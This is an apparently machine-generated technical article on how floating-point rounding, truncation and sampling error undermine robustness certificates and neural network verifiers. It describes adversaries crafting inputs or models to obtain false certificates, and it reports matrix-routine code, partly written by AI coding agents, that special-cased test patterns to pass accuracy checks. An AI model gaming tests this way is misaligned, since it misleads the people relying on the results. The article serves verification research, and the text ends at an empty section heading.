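# Idealized safety guarantees and the approximations that AI tools run

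## What a safety guarantee is about, and where approximation enters

In AI safety, a guarantee is a mathematical theorem about how a model behaves, not a record of its behavior on tests. Most of these theorems concern neural networks, which are functions that turn one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. A network does this by alternating matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear steps. The theorems assume real numbers with unlimited digits, and many also require an exact integral or an average over an extremely large set. Computers can't provide these, so the programs that check or explain networks use rounded numbers, finite sums and random samples. Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies such approximations, has methods for limiting the resulting error. Whether a proof about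 the exact version also covers the version that runs depends on the size of that error.

Three kinds of guarantee are common. A *robustness certificate* proves that a model gives the same answer for every input within a given distance of a particular input. *Formal verification* proves that every input in some region leads to an output with a required property. Both treat the model as a function on real numbers, computed in exact arithmetic. *Attribution axioms* are requirements on scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. Theorems about these axioms show that a particular formula, usually an exact integral or an exact average over all subsets of features, meets the requirements.

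Certificates address a well-known weakness of image classifiers, whose decisions can flip after a change too small for a person to notice. Formal verification covers more varied properties. Its oldest benchmark is a controller for aircraft collision avoidance, and one property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). For attributions, the classic theorem concerns the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) sets out four requirements and only this rule meets all four. A feature that never makes a difference gets zero. Interchangeable features get equal scores. Scores from two separate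 games add up when the games merge. The scores sum to the total, a requirement known as the *completeness axiom* or, among game theorists, efficiency.

A theorem's *ideal object* is the thing the theorem is about. The *deployed object* is the program that runs, with its number format, order of operations, sampling and hardware.

### From the theorem to the machine

One certification method shows the whole chain from an idealized guarantee to the approximation that a tool runs, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) documents most of its weak points. Suppose a classifier assigns an input x to class A. Its *margin* over a rival class B is the score of A minus the score of B. A *Lipschitz constant* L for the margin limits how much the margin can change per unit change of the input, so moving at most ε away from x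 lowers the margin by at most L × ε. The resulting theorem, which holds over the real numbers, is that if the margin at x is larger than L × ε for every rival class, the classifier assigns every input within ε of x to class A.

The next approximation enters in the algorithm that computes L. The standard bound multiplies together the operator norms of the layers, where a layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. Operator norms have no direct formula, so an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues estimated them by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and its transpose. The stretch factor converges to the norm (barring an unlucky starting vector), but the program stops after finitely many steps. This introduces *truncation error*, the error from stopping an infinite process early. Every intermediate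 value in power iteration lies at or below the true norm, so stopping early makes L too small, and the certifier can then issue false certificates. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with a method that approaches the norm from above. Stopping that method early loses some certificates but cannot create a false one.

*Rounding error* comes from storing and combining numbers with finitely many digits, and it affects both the certifier's calculation and the network's. Tobler and colleagues built a toy network with weights of about 10^-38, close to the smallest numbers that its format holds at full accuracy. Leino and colleagues' program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero for it, and so certified every output at every radius. Tobler and colleagues' own certifier avoids this by computing with exact fractions, but this removes rounding error only from the certifier's calculation.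 Its specification still describes the network in real numbers, as they acknowledge, while the network that people run rounds its results.

The last link is the environment. Cordeiro and colleagues list what can vary between installations: the order of additions, parallel execution, the algorithm that a library selects automatically for a given workload, the merging of adjacent layers for speed, and the rounding of standard mathematical functions. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in the ONNX exchange format, which leaves the order of operations open, so the proof covers the file's contents, but people rely on it for a running program. The error at this link is the *substitution* of the program for the file, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the "implementation gap". Specialised chips widen this gap because, according to the survey *Floating-point arithmetic*, machine-learning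 cores often lack clear documentation of how they calculate, which makes it very hard to prove anything about an algorithm that runs on them.

*Sampling error*, which comes from estimating an average with finitely many random draws, is almost absent from Lipschitz certification but is the main error when the ideal object is an average too large to compute. The exact Shapley value of a feature averages its contribution over every order in which the features could be added, and the work grows exponentially with the number of features. Rozemberczki and colleagues give an example with three players, and so six possible orders. The first player contributes 7 in four of the orders and 2 in the other two, so the exact value is 32/6, or about 5.33. An estimate from a single random order would be 7 or 2. With hundreds of features there are too many orders to compute, so every published score is an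 estimate of this kind from a larger sample. The Shapley value can also be written as an integral, which some programs evaluate at fixed intervals by the trapezoid rule, partly replacing sampling error with truncation error.

More steps reduce truncation error, more samples reduce sampling error, and more digits reduce rounding error, but none of these reduces the error from substitution. As *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out, a verifier that computed with a thousand digits would still describe a network that nobody runs.

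### Floating-point numbers

Nearly all networks compute in floating point, which is scientific notation in base 2. A number has a sign, a *significand* that holds its digits, and an *exponent* that sets its scale. Single precision, the usual format for networks, stores 23 binary digits of significand and 8 of exponent. Double precision stores 52 and 11. In both formats, an unstored leading 1 brings the significand to 24 or 53 digits.

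*What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020) explains that the gap between neighbouring representable numbers doubles at every power of 2, so larger numbers are further apart but the relative spacing stays roughly constant. The *unit roundoff*, u, is the largest relative error of one rounded operation, provided the result is neither too large nor too small for the format. It is 2^-11 (about 0.0005) in 16-bit half precision, 2^-24 (about 0.00000006) in single precision, and 2^-53 (about 10^-16) in double precision.

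An error of six parts in a hundred million can matter, as Szász and colleagues show with the sum 2^24 + 1 - 2^24, evaluated from left to right. In single precision, the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 2^24 (16,777,216) is 2, so the machine rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2^24 then gives 0. Double precision can represent 16,777,217 and gives the correct answer, 1. The single-precision rounding was within the permitted relative error, but after the subtraction the error is as large as the correct answer.

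The order of operations also matters. If the machine subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, it gets 1 in single precision as well. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. Each output of a layer is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and the hardware and software determine how these are grouped. Until the grouping is fixed, a network in floating point has no single correct output for a given input.

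### Soundness, completeness and slack

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a property true when it is false. It is *complete* if it proves every true property, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attributions. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Always answering "true" would make it complete, but this is worse than useless because it would also declare false properties true.

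For certificates, the same two ideas apply to a radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, call a certified radius sound if no input within it changes the answer, and complete if any larger radius would include an input that does. Some methods achieve both in exact arithmetic. For a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes, for example, the certified radius is the distance to the boundary. Most methods for neural networks are conservative and return a radius smaller than the true one. A third group, including randomized smoothing, estimates a radius from random samples, and that radius is sound only with high probability. Jin and colleagues distinguish the ideal radius from the one a program computes, because rounding can make the computed radius larger. If an input within the computed radius changes the answer, the program has issued a *false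 certificate*.

A claim of soundness is always about a particular object, but the literature has often not specified which one. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the full-precision network, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs of the deployed network, and prove that the first does not guarantee the second. Interval arithmetic carries lower and upper bounds through a calculation, rounding them outward. This can protect the verifier's own calculations from rounding error, but it does not establish which network has been verified.

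The error a certificate can tolerate can be calculated from the margin, the Lipschitz constant and the radius. Suppose the margin at x is 0.30, the Lipschitz constant is 0.9 and the radius is 0.3. The margin must exceed 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and it does so by 0.03, which is the *slack*. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, proves a version of the check that allows for rounding in the network. It subtracts two error bounds from the slack and requires the result to be positive. Two bounds are needed because the argument involves two runs of the network, one at x, where the certifier reads off the margin, and one at an unknown neighbour of x, where the margin must stay positive. If the bounds total 0.000001, 0.029999 remains and the certificate holds, but if they total 0.05, the result is -0.02 and the proof fails.

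That does not yet make the certificate false, because L × ε usually overestimates how far the margin falls. If the margin in the example could fall by only 0.20 on the way to the worst neighbour, rather than 0.27, the rounding errors would have to exceed 0.10 before any neighbour changed class. According to Murray, a refutation needs errors larger than the slack plus the conservatism of the check. Errors in L also use up slack. If power iteration had estimated L as 0.9 when the true constant was 1.05, the real threshold would be 0.315, above the margin, even without rounding.

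A complete verifier does not underestimate robustness, so the only protection against rounding error is the input's own slack, and some inputs have almost none. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) proves that if a continuous network is robust at some input of a class, and does not put every input in that class, then it has inputs that are robust by an arbitrarily small amount. So whatever the rounding error is, some points in the idealised input space have less slack than that. How often anyone meets such a point depends heavily on whether somebody is looking for one.

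### Ordinary use, crafted inputs, crafted models

In *ordinary use*, nobody tries to exploit an error. Sampling error still occurs in full, since two people who run the same attribution tool with different random draws will get different scores. Rounding error also occurs, but for conventionally trained networks in single precision it is usually tiny compared with the slack, as Murray finds for three image classifiers.

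With *crafted inputs*, the network is fixed and an adversary chooses its inputs. Jin and colleagues designed only the perturbation, without changing the models or the starting images. Jia and Rinard also adjusted the brightness of the starting image until it lay at the edge of what the verifier would accept.

With *crafted models*, the adversary supplies the weights, and perhaps the architecture, and can make the rounding error as large as the attack requires. Murray did this by adding a huge constant inside a network and cancelling it one layer later. The change has almost no effect in real arithmetic and doesn't alter the certifier's analysis of the network, but it causes large errors in floating point. This adversary is strong but realistic because, as Jia and Rinard point out, a company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

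### Approximation errors and programming bugs

Some false certificates come from bugs rather than approximation. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the certifier by Leino and colleagues, and only one, the Lipschitz constant of zero, came from floating point. The other two were bugs. The first made the code certify any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an output lies on the boundary between classes. The second made the code add 10^-9 to a vector's length before dividing by it. For layers with small weights, this addition was much larger than the length, so the Lipschitz constants came out far too low.

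An adversary could exploit the second bug to obtain many false certificates. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, with no special robustness, and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

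If the same code had unlimited digits, steps and samples, truncation, sampling and rounding errors would vanish, but a bug would remain. This test separates the two sorts of failure in most cases. It is less clear for the 10^-9, which was itself a guard against division by zero.

Bugs of this kind also occur in verifiers that are sound by design. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with planted counterexamples that the usual attacks fail to find, then ran well-known verifiers on them. Two of the verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported some of the networks as robust where a counterexample was known to exist. The bug was in a library that both use. Its method for layers that average small patches of an image relied on each patch beginning where the previous one ends, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when patches overlapped or left gaps.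 The library's developers have since corrected this, and both verifiers have adopted the fix.

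## How numerical analysis certifies error bounds

A certificate remains valid after rounding if its slack is larger than the rounding error. Measuring that error would require the exact result, which the computer usually can't produce, so numerical analysts prove an upper limit on the error. An *a priori bound* is derived before the computation and depends only on the size and type of the problem. An *a posteriori bound* also uses the computed numbers, which often makes it tighter.

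### Forward error, backward error and conditioning

The *forward error* is the distance between the computed answer and the exact one. The *backward error* is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. If the backward error is small, the program has solved a problem very close to the one it was given. James Wilkinson made backward error a standard tool in the 1960s, and Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms* is the usual modern reference.

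A small backward error doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, because some problems magnify small changes in their input. The *condition number* is the largest factor by which a problem can magnify a small relative change. Higham and Mary (2019) point out in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* that multiplying a bound on the backward error by the condition number gives a bound on the forward error.

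The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the exact solution x = 1, y = 1. If a program returns x = 0, y = 2, the first equation holds exactly, and the second gives 2.0002 instead of 2.0001. The backward error is tiny, since changing one input by 0.0001 would make the answer exact, yet both unknowns are wrong by 1. The equations describe two almost parallel lines, so a slight shift in one line moves the crossing point a long way. The condition number, which measures this sensitivity, is about 40,000.

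Rump's (2010) survey of methods for computing rigorous error bounds gives a rule of thumb for linear systems. Double precision carries about 16 decimal digits, so if the condition number is 10^k, no more than about 16 − k digits of the computed solution are correct.

A common check is to repeat a calculation with more digits, but the answer can stay the same and still be wrong. Rump built a formula for which this happens. For the inputs 77617 and 33096, single, double and extended precision all give about 1.1726, but the true value is about −0.8274. The largest terms should add up to −2, but in all three formats they happen to cancel to 0.

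### The error of a dot product

Each neuron in a network computes a *dot product* by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding up the products. Bounding the error of a whole network therefore starts with bounding the error of one dot product.

The derivation begins with the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, in which every operation returns the exact result multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is at most u in size. Suppose a program computes x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ from left to right. The first product picks up one factor (1 + δ) from the multiplication and one more from each of the n − 1 additions. Later products go through fewer additions. So the computed sum is the exact sum with each product multiplied by at most n such factors. Multiplied together, n of these factors can't exceed (1 + u)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(1 − nu) as long as nu is less than 1. Subtracting 1 gives the largest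 possible relative change to any product, nu/(1 − nu), and so

|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|x₁y₁| + |x₂y₂| + … + |xₙyₙ|).

The bound holds for every order of addition, because each product goes through at most n roundings in any order. It therefore covers a network whose file does not specify the order, provided that each operation follows the assumed rounding model.

The bound's usefulness depends on the number format. The table gives the factor nu/(1 − nu) for a dot product of length 1,000, and the length at which nu reaches 1 and the bound no longer applies. The shorter formats include bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significand digits than half precision. Their unit roundoffs come from a talk by Mary and Higham (2019) on the same work as their paper.

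| Format | u | Factor at n = 1,000 | No bound from n = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2^-53 | 1.1 × 10^-13 | about 9 × 10^15 |
| Single | 2^-24 | 6.0 × 10^-5 | 16,777,216 |
| Half | 2^-11 | 0.95 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 2^-8 | none | 256 |
| 8-bit | 2^-4 | none | 16 |

In single precision the bound is small enough to be useful. In half precision it allows an error of 95% of the sum of the absolute products, so it provides almost no information. Layers with more than 2,048 inputs are common in large networks.

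The bound is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the products, not to the answer, so it is weak when large terms cancel. In the earlier sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the absolute values add up to about 33.5 million, and the exact answer is 1. The bound for two additions in single precision is about 4, and the actual error was 1.

A program can recover much of this lost accuracy without a wider format. When a machine adds two floating-point numbers and rounds to the nearest result, the rounding error is also a floating-point number. A method Donald Knuth published in 1969 computes this error in five further operations. In the example, the method returns 2^24 as the sum and 1 as the error. Summing the errors separately and adding their total at the end gives the correct answer. According to Rump, the result is as good as if it had been computed with twice as many digits, and the bound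 for this example falls from 4 to about a millionth.

Even the worst-case bound has conditions, because the standard model fails when a result underflows, meaning that it is too close to zero for the format to represent with full precision. Higham and Mary took 1,164 matrices from real applications and split each into two triangular factors, the first step in solving a linear system. Underflow caused the error to exceed the worst-case bound for 25 of them. A rigorous analysis adds a small absolute error term to the bound for each multiplication that might underflow.

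### Bounds that hold with high probability

The worst-case bound covers the case where every rounding error is as large as possible and pushes the result in the same direction. Usually some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Wilkinson's rule of thumb was to replace the constant in an error bound by its square root, and Higham and Mary gave this a rigorous basis by assuming that the rounding errors are independent random variables with mean zero. They don't need to know the distribution of the errors, and n doesn't have to be large.

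Under these assumptions, the factor nu/(1 − nu) drops to roughly λ√n × u, where the analyst chooses λ. The bound for a dot product then fails with probability at most about 2n × e^(−λ²/2). For n = 1,000 in half precision, the worst-case factor is 0.95, while λ = 5 gives a factor of about 0.08 that holds with a probability above 99%. Even this bound is loose in practice. When Higham and Mary computed 5,000 dot products of random numbers between 0 and 1 in single precision, the bound with λ = 1 held for all but one. In half precision at lengths around 1,000, they measured errors of about 0.01.

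Rounding is deterministic, however, and Higham and Mary give two cases where the assumptions fail. The first is a very long sum of positive numbers. The running total eventually grows so large that the machine loses each new term, as it lost the 1 in 2^24 + 1, and the errors then all have the same sign. This began to break the bound after about a million terms in single precision, and it happens after about ten thousand in half precision. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) reports the same failure for long non-negative vectors. The second case is a sum of identical terms. The error of each addition stays the same until the total passes the next power of 2, so the errors are not independent and can accumulate.

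With other data, the errors can be smaller than the theory predicts. When Higham and Mary drew the entries between −1 and 1, the errors grew more slowly than √n. They later treated the data as random too, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, and proved much smaller bounds for data whose mean is at or near zero.

Hardware can make part of the assumption true by using *stochastic rounding*, which rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer neighbour more likely. Connolly, Higham and Mary (2020), in *Stochastic Rounding and its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, proved that the errors then have mean zero whatever the earlier errors were. This weaker form of independence is enough for bounds that grow with √n. Connolly (2021), in *Stochastic Rounding*, explains that stochastic rounding also prevents a long sum from getting stuck,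 because some of the roundings go in the "wrong" direction.

With ordinary rounding, a probabilistic bound is reasonable evidence about normal use but weak protection against crafted inputs. An adversary who knows the number format and the order of operations can look for inputs whose rounding errors reinforce each other, and the stated probability does not apply to those inputs.

### Interval arithmetic

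Interval arithmetic avoids probability by replacing every number with a lower and an upper limit. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) gives the rules. To add two intervals, the program adds the lower limits together and the upper limits together. To subtract, it takes the first lower limit minus the second upper limit, and the first upper limit minus the second lower limit. To multiply, it forms all four products of the limits and keeps the smallest and the largest. After each operation it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, using rounding modes that standard processors provide.

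A machine that keeps three decimal digits can bound a neuron's output when the weight is known to lie in [2.31, 2.33] and the input in [3.74, 3.76]. The smallest product is 8.6394, which the machine rounds down to 8.63. The largest is 8.7608, which it rounds up to 8.77. Subtracting 8.70 gives [−0.07, 0.07]. Applying the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then gives [0, 0.07]. The exact output lies in this interval for every weight and input in the original ranges. Since each step keeps the true value inside its interval, a program of any length does so too.

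Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide because it does not track how numbers depend on each other. If x lies in [3.14, 3.15], the interval for x − x is [−0.01, 0.01], although the answer is always 0, because the rule for subtraction treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated numbers. This *dependency problem* can make the bounds useless. Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step, finds the square root of 2 to 15 digits in about five steps. Rump replaced each of its operations with an interval operation and started from [1.4, 1.5]. After five steps the interval was [−12.2, 8.5], which contains the square root of 2 but is much wider than the starting interval.

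Rump's second version solves the problem by reformulating the method. It evaluates the function at a single point inside the interval and uses an interval only for the slope. Starting from the wider interval [1, 2], it determines the root to about 14 digits in four steps.

A related overestimate can arise in networks because every input to a layer can affect many outputs. Intervals describe a box with sides parallel to the axes, but multiplying by a matrix can rotate the box. Rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in a new upright square increases the width by a factor of √2. If this happens at every layer, the overestimates compound.

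There are two general remedies, which the function x(1 − x) illustrates. For x in [0, 1], the true range is [0, 0.25], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1]. *Subdivision* cuts the input range into pieces and evaluates each one separately. Two pieces give [0, 0.5], four give [0, 0.375] and eight give [0, 0.3125]. *Affine arithmetic* writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of error symbols, each of which lies between −1 and 1. With the same symbol e in both, x is 0.5 + 0.5e and 1 − x is 0.5 − 0.5e. Their product is 0.25 − 0.25e². The usual rule replaces the squared term with a new symbol of the same size, which gives [0, 0.5] without any subdivision. For x − x the symbols cancel, leaving 0 plus a small allowance for rounding. Affine arithmetic takes more work per operation because the program has to keep track of all the symbols.

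Subdivision can tighten even very poor bounds. For a function involving a hyperbolic sine, Rump's direct interval evaluation gave an upper limit of 4 × 10^13, when the true maximum was about 6.72. Rump then halved the range repeatedly and used the derivative to identify pieces on which the function only rises or only falls. This lowered the limit to 19.2 after 31 function evaluations and 6.83 after 159. That function had one input. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs once would produce 2^100 boxes, so subdivision becomes impractical for large networks unless the program can choose which few ranges to split.

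Unlike an interval bound, which can be too wide, an ordinary optimiser can miss the worst point altogether. On a similar function, MATLAB's minimiser reported a lowest value of −0.04, although the function goes down to about −0.30. An adversarial attack is also a search, so its failure doesn't establish that a network is robust.

### Integrals and their remainders

Replacing an integral with a finite sum causes truncation error, which has an exact formula. The trapezoid rule divides the range from a to b into steps of width h and joins the function's values with straight lines. Its error is (b − a)h²/12 times the second derivative at some unknown point in the range. Simpson's rule fits parabolas instead, and its error is (b − a)h⁴/180 times the fourth derivative at some unknown point. A bound on the derivative over the whole range therefore gives a bound on the error.

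For the integral of eˣ from 0 to 1, every derivative is at most e, about 2.718. With ten steps, the trapezoid rule's error is at most 0.0023 and Simpson's rule's is at most 0.0000015. Doubling the number of steps divides the first bound by 4 and the second by 16. Both bounds require a smooth function. This matters for attributions defined as integrals, because networks built from ReLUs have kinks.

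Verified integration automates this. The program computes an interval that contains the fourth derivative over the whole range, evaluates Simpson's sum in interval arithmetic, and combines the two. The resulting interval contains the true integral because it accounts for both rounding and truncation errors.

Rump tried this on the integral of sin(x + eˣ) from 0 to 8, a range over which the function oscillates hundreds of times. MATLAB's standard routine returned 0.2511 without a warning. The true value is about 0.3474, so every decimal digit was wrong. With 4,096 steps, the simple verified method returned [−51, 52], an interval so wide that the method clearly needed more steps. With 16,384 steps, it returned [0.14, 0.55]. A more refined verified routine gave nine digits in 1.27 seconds, while the standard routine took 1.77 seconds.

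### Approximate first, enclose afterwards

In the methods that Rump's survey covers, an ordinary program first finds an approximate solution quickly, with no guarantee. A second program then checks the conditions of a theorem. If they hold, an exact solution exists within a certain distance of the approximation. The first program may use any shortcut, because the proof depends only on the check.

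For a linear system, written Ax = b with a matrix A and an unknown vector x, the first program computes an approximate solution x̃ and an approximate inverse R of the matrix. If R were the exact inverse, R times A would be the identity matrix I. The theorem says that if the norm of I − RA is less than 1, the system has exactly one solution, and its distance from x̃ is at most

‖R(b − Ax̃)‖ / (1 − ‖I − RA‖).

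The program evaluates both norms with outward rounding. The bound is a posteriori because it depends on x̃ and R, which the first program computed.

For the two nearly parallel lines, the exact inverse of the matrix has the rows (10001, −10000) and (−10000, 10000). The bad answer x = 0, y = 2 left the equations off by only 0.0001, but multiplying that discrepancy by the inverse gives an error bound of 1 in each unknown, which equals the actual error. If the program stores the inverse with only four digits, 10001 becomes 10000. The norm of I − RA is then 2, so the theorem doesn't apply and the method returns no bound.

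A refinement gives tighter results and works for nonlinear equations too. The program puts a small box around the approximate solution, enlarges it slightly, and uses interval arithmetic to compute where a Newton-like step sends the whole box. If the image lies strictly inside the box, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the box contains exactly one solution. If not, the program tries a larger box, and it gives up after a set number of attempts.

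These methods can prove only statements that remain true when the data change slightly. They can prove that a matrix has an inverse, but not that it has none, because an arbitrarily small change to a matrix without an inverse can give it one. Likewise, an interval-based robustness verifier can certify an input that has some slack, but it can't decide the case of one exactly on the boundary.

A rigorous enclosure also applies only to the problem that was actually solved. Rump took an equation that models a heated metal band and replaced the continuous band with a grid of points. The original equation's nontrivial solution is known to be unique and symmetric, yet the verification method proved that the grid equations have a solution that is far from symmetric. The proof is correct, but that solution does not describe the metal band. This is the same substitution error, without a neural network.

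### Answers with a stated tolerance

Verifying a network means checking whether a set of equations and inequalities over the real numbers has a solution, since any solution is a counterexample. If the formulas can include the sine function, no algorithm can answer every such question. Gao, Avigad and Clarke showed in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) that a small change to the question makes it answerable.

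The user picks a tolerance δ greater than zero, and the procedure returns one of two answers. "Unsat" means the original formula has no solution. "δ-sat" means a loosened version, in which each equation f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ, has a solution. When both statements are true, the procedure may return either answer. For example, the equation x² + 0.001 = 0 has no real solution. With δ = 0.01, both answers are allowed, since x = 0 satisfies the loosened version. With δ = 0.0001, only "unsat" is correct.

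A short proof shows that this always works if each variable has a bounded range and the functions can be computed to any desired accuracy. For a single equation f = 0, the procedure lays a grid over the region, fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and some nearby grid point. It then computes f at each grid point to within δ/8. If some computed value is below δ/2 in size, the true value there is below 5δ/8, so the loosened equation has a solution. If no computed value is that small, the true value is at least 3δ/8 in size at every grid point and at least δ/8 everywhere else, so f is never zero. The procedure never has to distinguish zero from a number extremely close to zero, which no finite number of digits can guarantee.

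Practical solvers replace the grid with intervals and discard boxes that can't contain a solution. For x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4], the solver can discard every y above 2, since y² would be more than 4 and x is at most 2. It keeps discarding and splitting until no boxes remain, which proves "unsat", or until it has a box small enough to justify "δ-sat". The problem is still NP-complete for formulas built from polynomials, exponentials and sines, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

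When the formula describes a safety violation, the tolerance only makes the check more cautious. "Unsat" means that the system is safe, while "δ-sat" means that it is unsafe or that a perturbation no larger than δ would make it so. Gao and colleagues argue that such a system "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice", so "δ-sat" is a useful answer too. But "unsat" applies to real arithmetic. To cover a network that rounds, the user has to include the rounding error in the formula, for example by asking whether the margin can fall below the error bound and not just below zero.

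### Proofs that rely on certified arithmetic

Mathematicians have used these methods to settle questions that ordinary simulation could not. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three differential equations whose computed solutions trace a butterfly-shaped figure and never settle down. For decades nobody could rule out that this *strange attractor* came from the computer's errors. In work published in full in 2002, Warwick Tucker proved that the equations do have a strange attractor, which solved one of the problems on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century.

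Tucker chose a plane that the solutions cross repeatedly and covered the relevant part of it with small rectangles. Interval arithmetic gave rigorous bounds on where each rectangle lands when the flow returns it to the plane. The images all stayed within the covered region, and bounds on how much the flow stretches them proved that the dynamics are chaotic. Solutions that pass close to the origin can take arbitrarily long to return, so no finite computation can cover them all. Tucker handled that area by mathematical analysis. The attractor also persists under small changes to the equations, which gave the proof the margin for error it required.

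An error analysis can contain mistakes. LAProof, a library for the proof assistant Rocq, provides machine-checked proofs of error bounds for dot products, matrix-vector products and matrix-matrix products, including the effects of underflow. It also links these bounds to C programs, so the proofs cover the code as well as the formulas. Murray built the theory of a floating-point robustness certifier on LAProof.

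Such libraries are still rare. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, searched Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, and found that 13 of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern finite precision or the stability and convergence of numerical methods. They are building a Lean library that already includes selected material from all 28 chapters of Higham's textbook.

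Their reason is an audit of code from a 2026 competition for fast matrix routines on graphics processors, some of it written with AI coding agents. The task was to factor a matrix into two simpler ones, and the winning entry ran 107 times faster than the baseline, which used NVIDIA's routine. The five leading entries had passed every accuracy test. Fountoulakis and colleagues then ran 1,050 further test cases from the same generator, with the same accuracy requirements. The winner failed 155 of them, each of the other four failed at least three, and the baseline failed none. Four of the five entries contained special code for patterns that the test generator produced. An error bound covers every input that meets its assumptions, so code cannot satisfy it by being accurate only on those patterns.

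### What certified bounds cost

All the certified methods return an error bound with the answer, as an interval, a distance or a tolerance. When they can't establish a useful bound, they return a very wide interval or no answer, whereas an ordinary numerical program often does neither.

How much computing time verification adds depends heavily on the algorithm's design. In Rump's tests, multiplying two interval matrices by the textbook rules took 110 to 145 times as long as an ordinary multiplication. Storing each interval as a midpoint and a radius let the program use fast standard routines and cut this to four or five times, though the intervals can be somewhat wider. Solving a linear system with a verified bound took six to eight times as long as solving it without one. For two well-behaved integrals, computing a verified result was more than ten times slower than computing an unverified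 one.

Certified methods also fail on some problems that an ordinary program solves correctly. The standard method for linear systems, with each operation replaced by an interval operation, failed on 96% of random matrices with 60 rows and on all of those with 70, although ordinary arithmetic handles such matrices easily. The approximate-then-enclose method handles systems of 2,000 equations, but it failed at that size when the condition number reached 10^14.

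The guarantees also depend on the machine. Rump's proofs assume that the processor, compiler and operating system work as specified. Outward rounding also needs software that lets a program choose the rounding direction, and Tsao and Talbot note that PyTorch, a library widely used to build and run neural networks, does not offer this choice.

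## Rounding errors inside neural network verifiers

Most neural network verifiers prove theorems about real numbers but calculate in ordinary floating point, because exact or outward-rounded arithmetic would slow them down. Where the resulting errors can do damage depends on how the verifier works, and there are two main kinds.

### How a verifier searches for a counterexample

To prove robustness, a complete verifier checks whether any input in the region has a margin of zero or less. It encodes this check as constraints and passes them to a general-purpose solver. The ReLUs make the problem difficult, because everything else in a typical network is linear.

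Many verifiers use *mixed-integer linear programming*, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. To encode y = ReLU(x), the verifier first computes limits l and u for x. If both limits have the same sign, the ReLU either passes x through or outputs zero, and needs no special treatment. Otherwise the verifier adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

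y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ x − l × (1 − a).

The value of a determines which of the two cases of the ReLU applies. When a = 0, y is 0 and x is at most 0, and when a = 1, y equals x and x is at least 0.

Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1 and the margin is 0.3 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x). The margin is 0.3 + x when both switches are on, which requires x ≥ 0, and 0.3 when both are off. The minimum is 0.3, so the network is robust. A network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of switches, and solvers use *branch and bound* to avoid trying them all. They let the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and can only lower the minimum. If the minimum is still positive, the solver discards the whole branch. Other verifiers use *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT). They write the question as a logical formula and search for values that make it true.

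*Bound propagation* avoids the search by computing limits on each layer's outputs from limits on its inputs. With plain intervals, ReLU(2x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1], so the margin in the example is at least 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. A method called CROWN uses straight lines as bounds instead. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(2x) is at least 0.5x. Subtracting the first line from the second cancels x and gives a margin of at least −0.2. This is closer to the true minimum of 0.3, but the answer is still "unknown". Splitting the input range at zero makes both ReLUs linear on each half and gives exactly 0.3. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines such lines with branch and bound and runs on graphics cards.

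### Where the rounding enters

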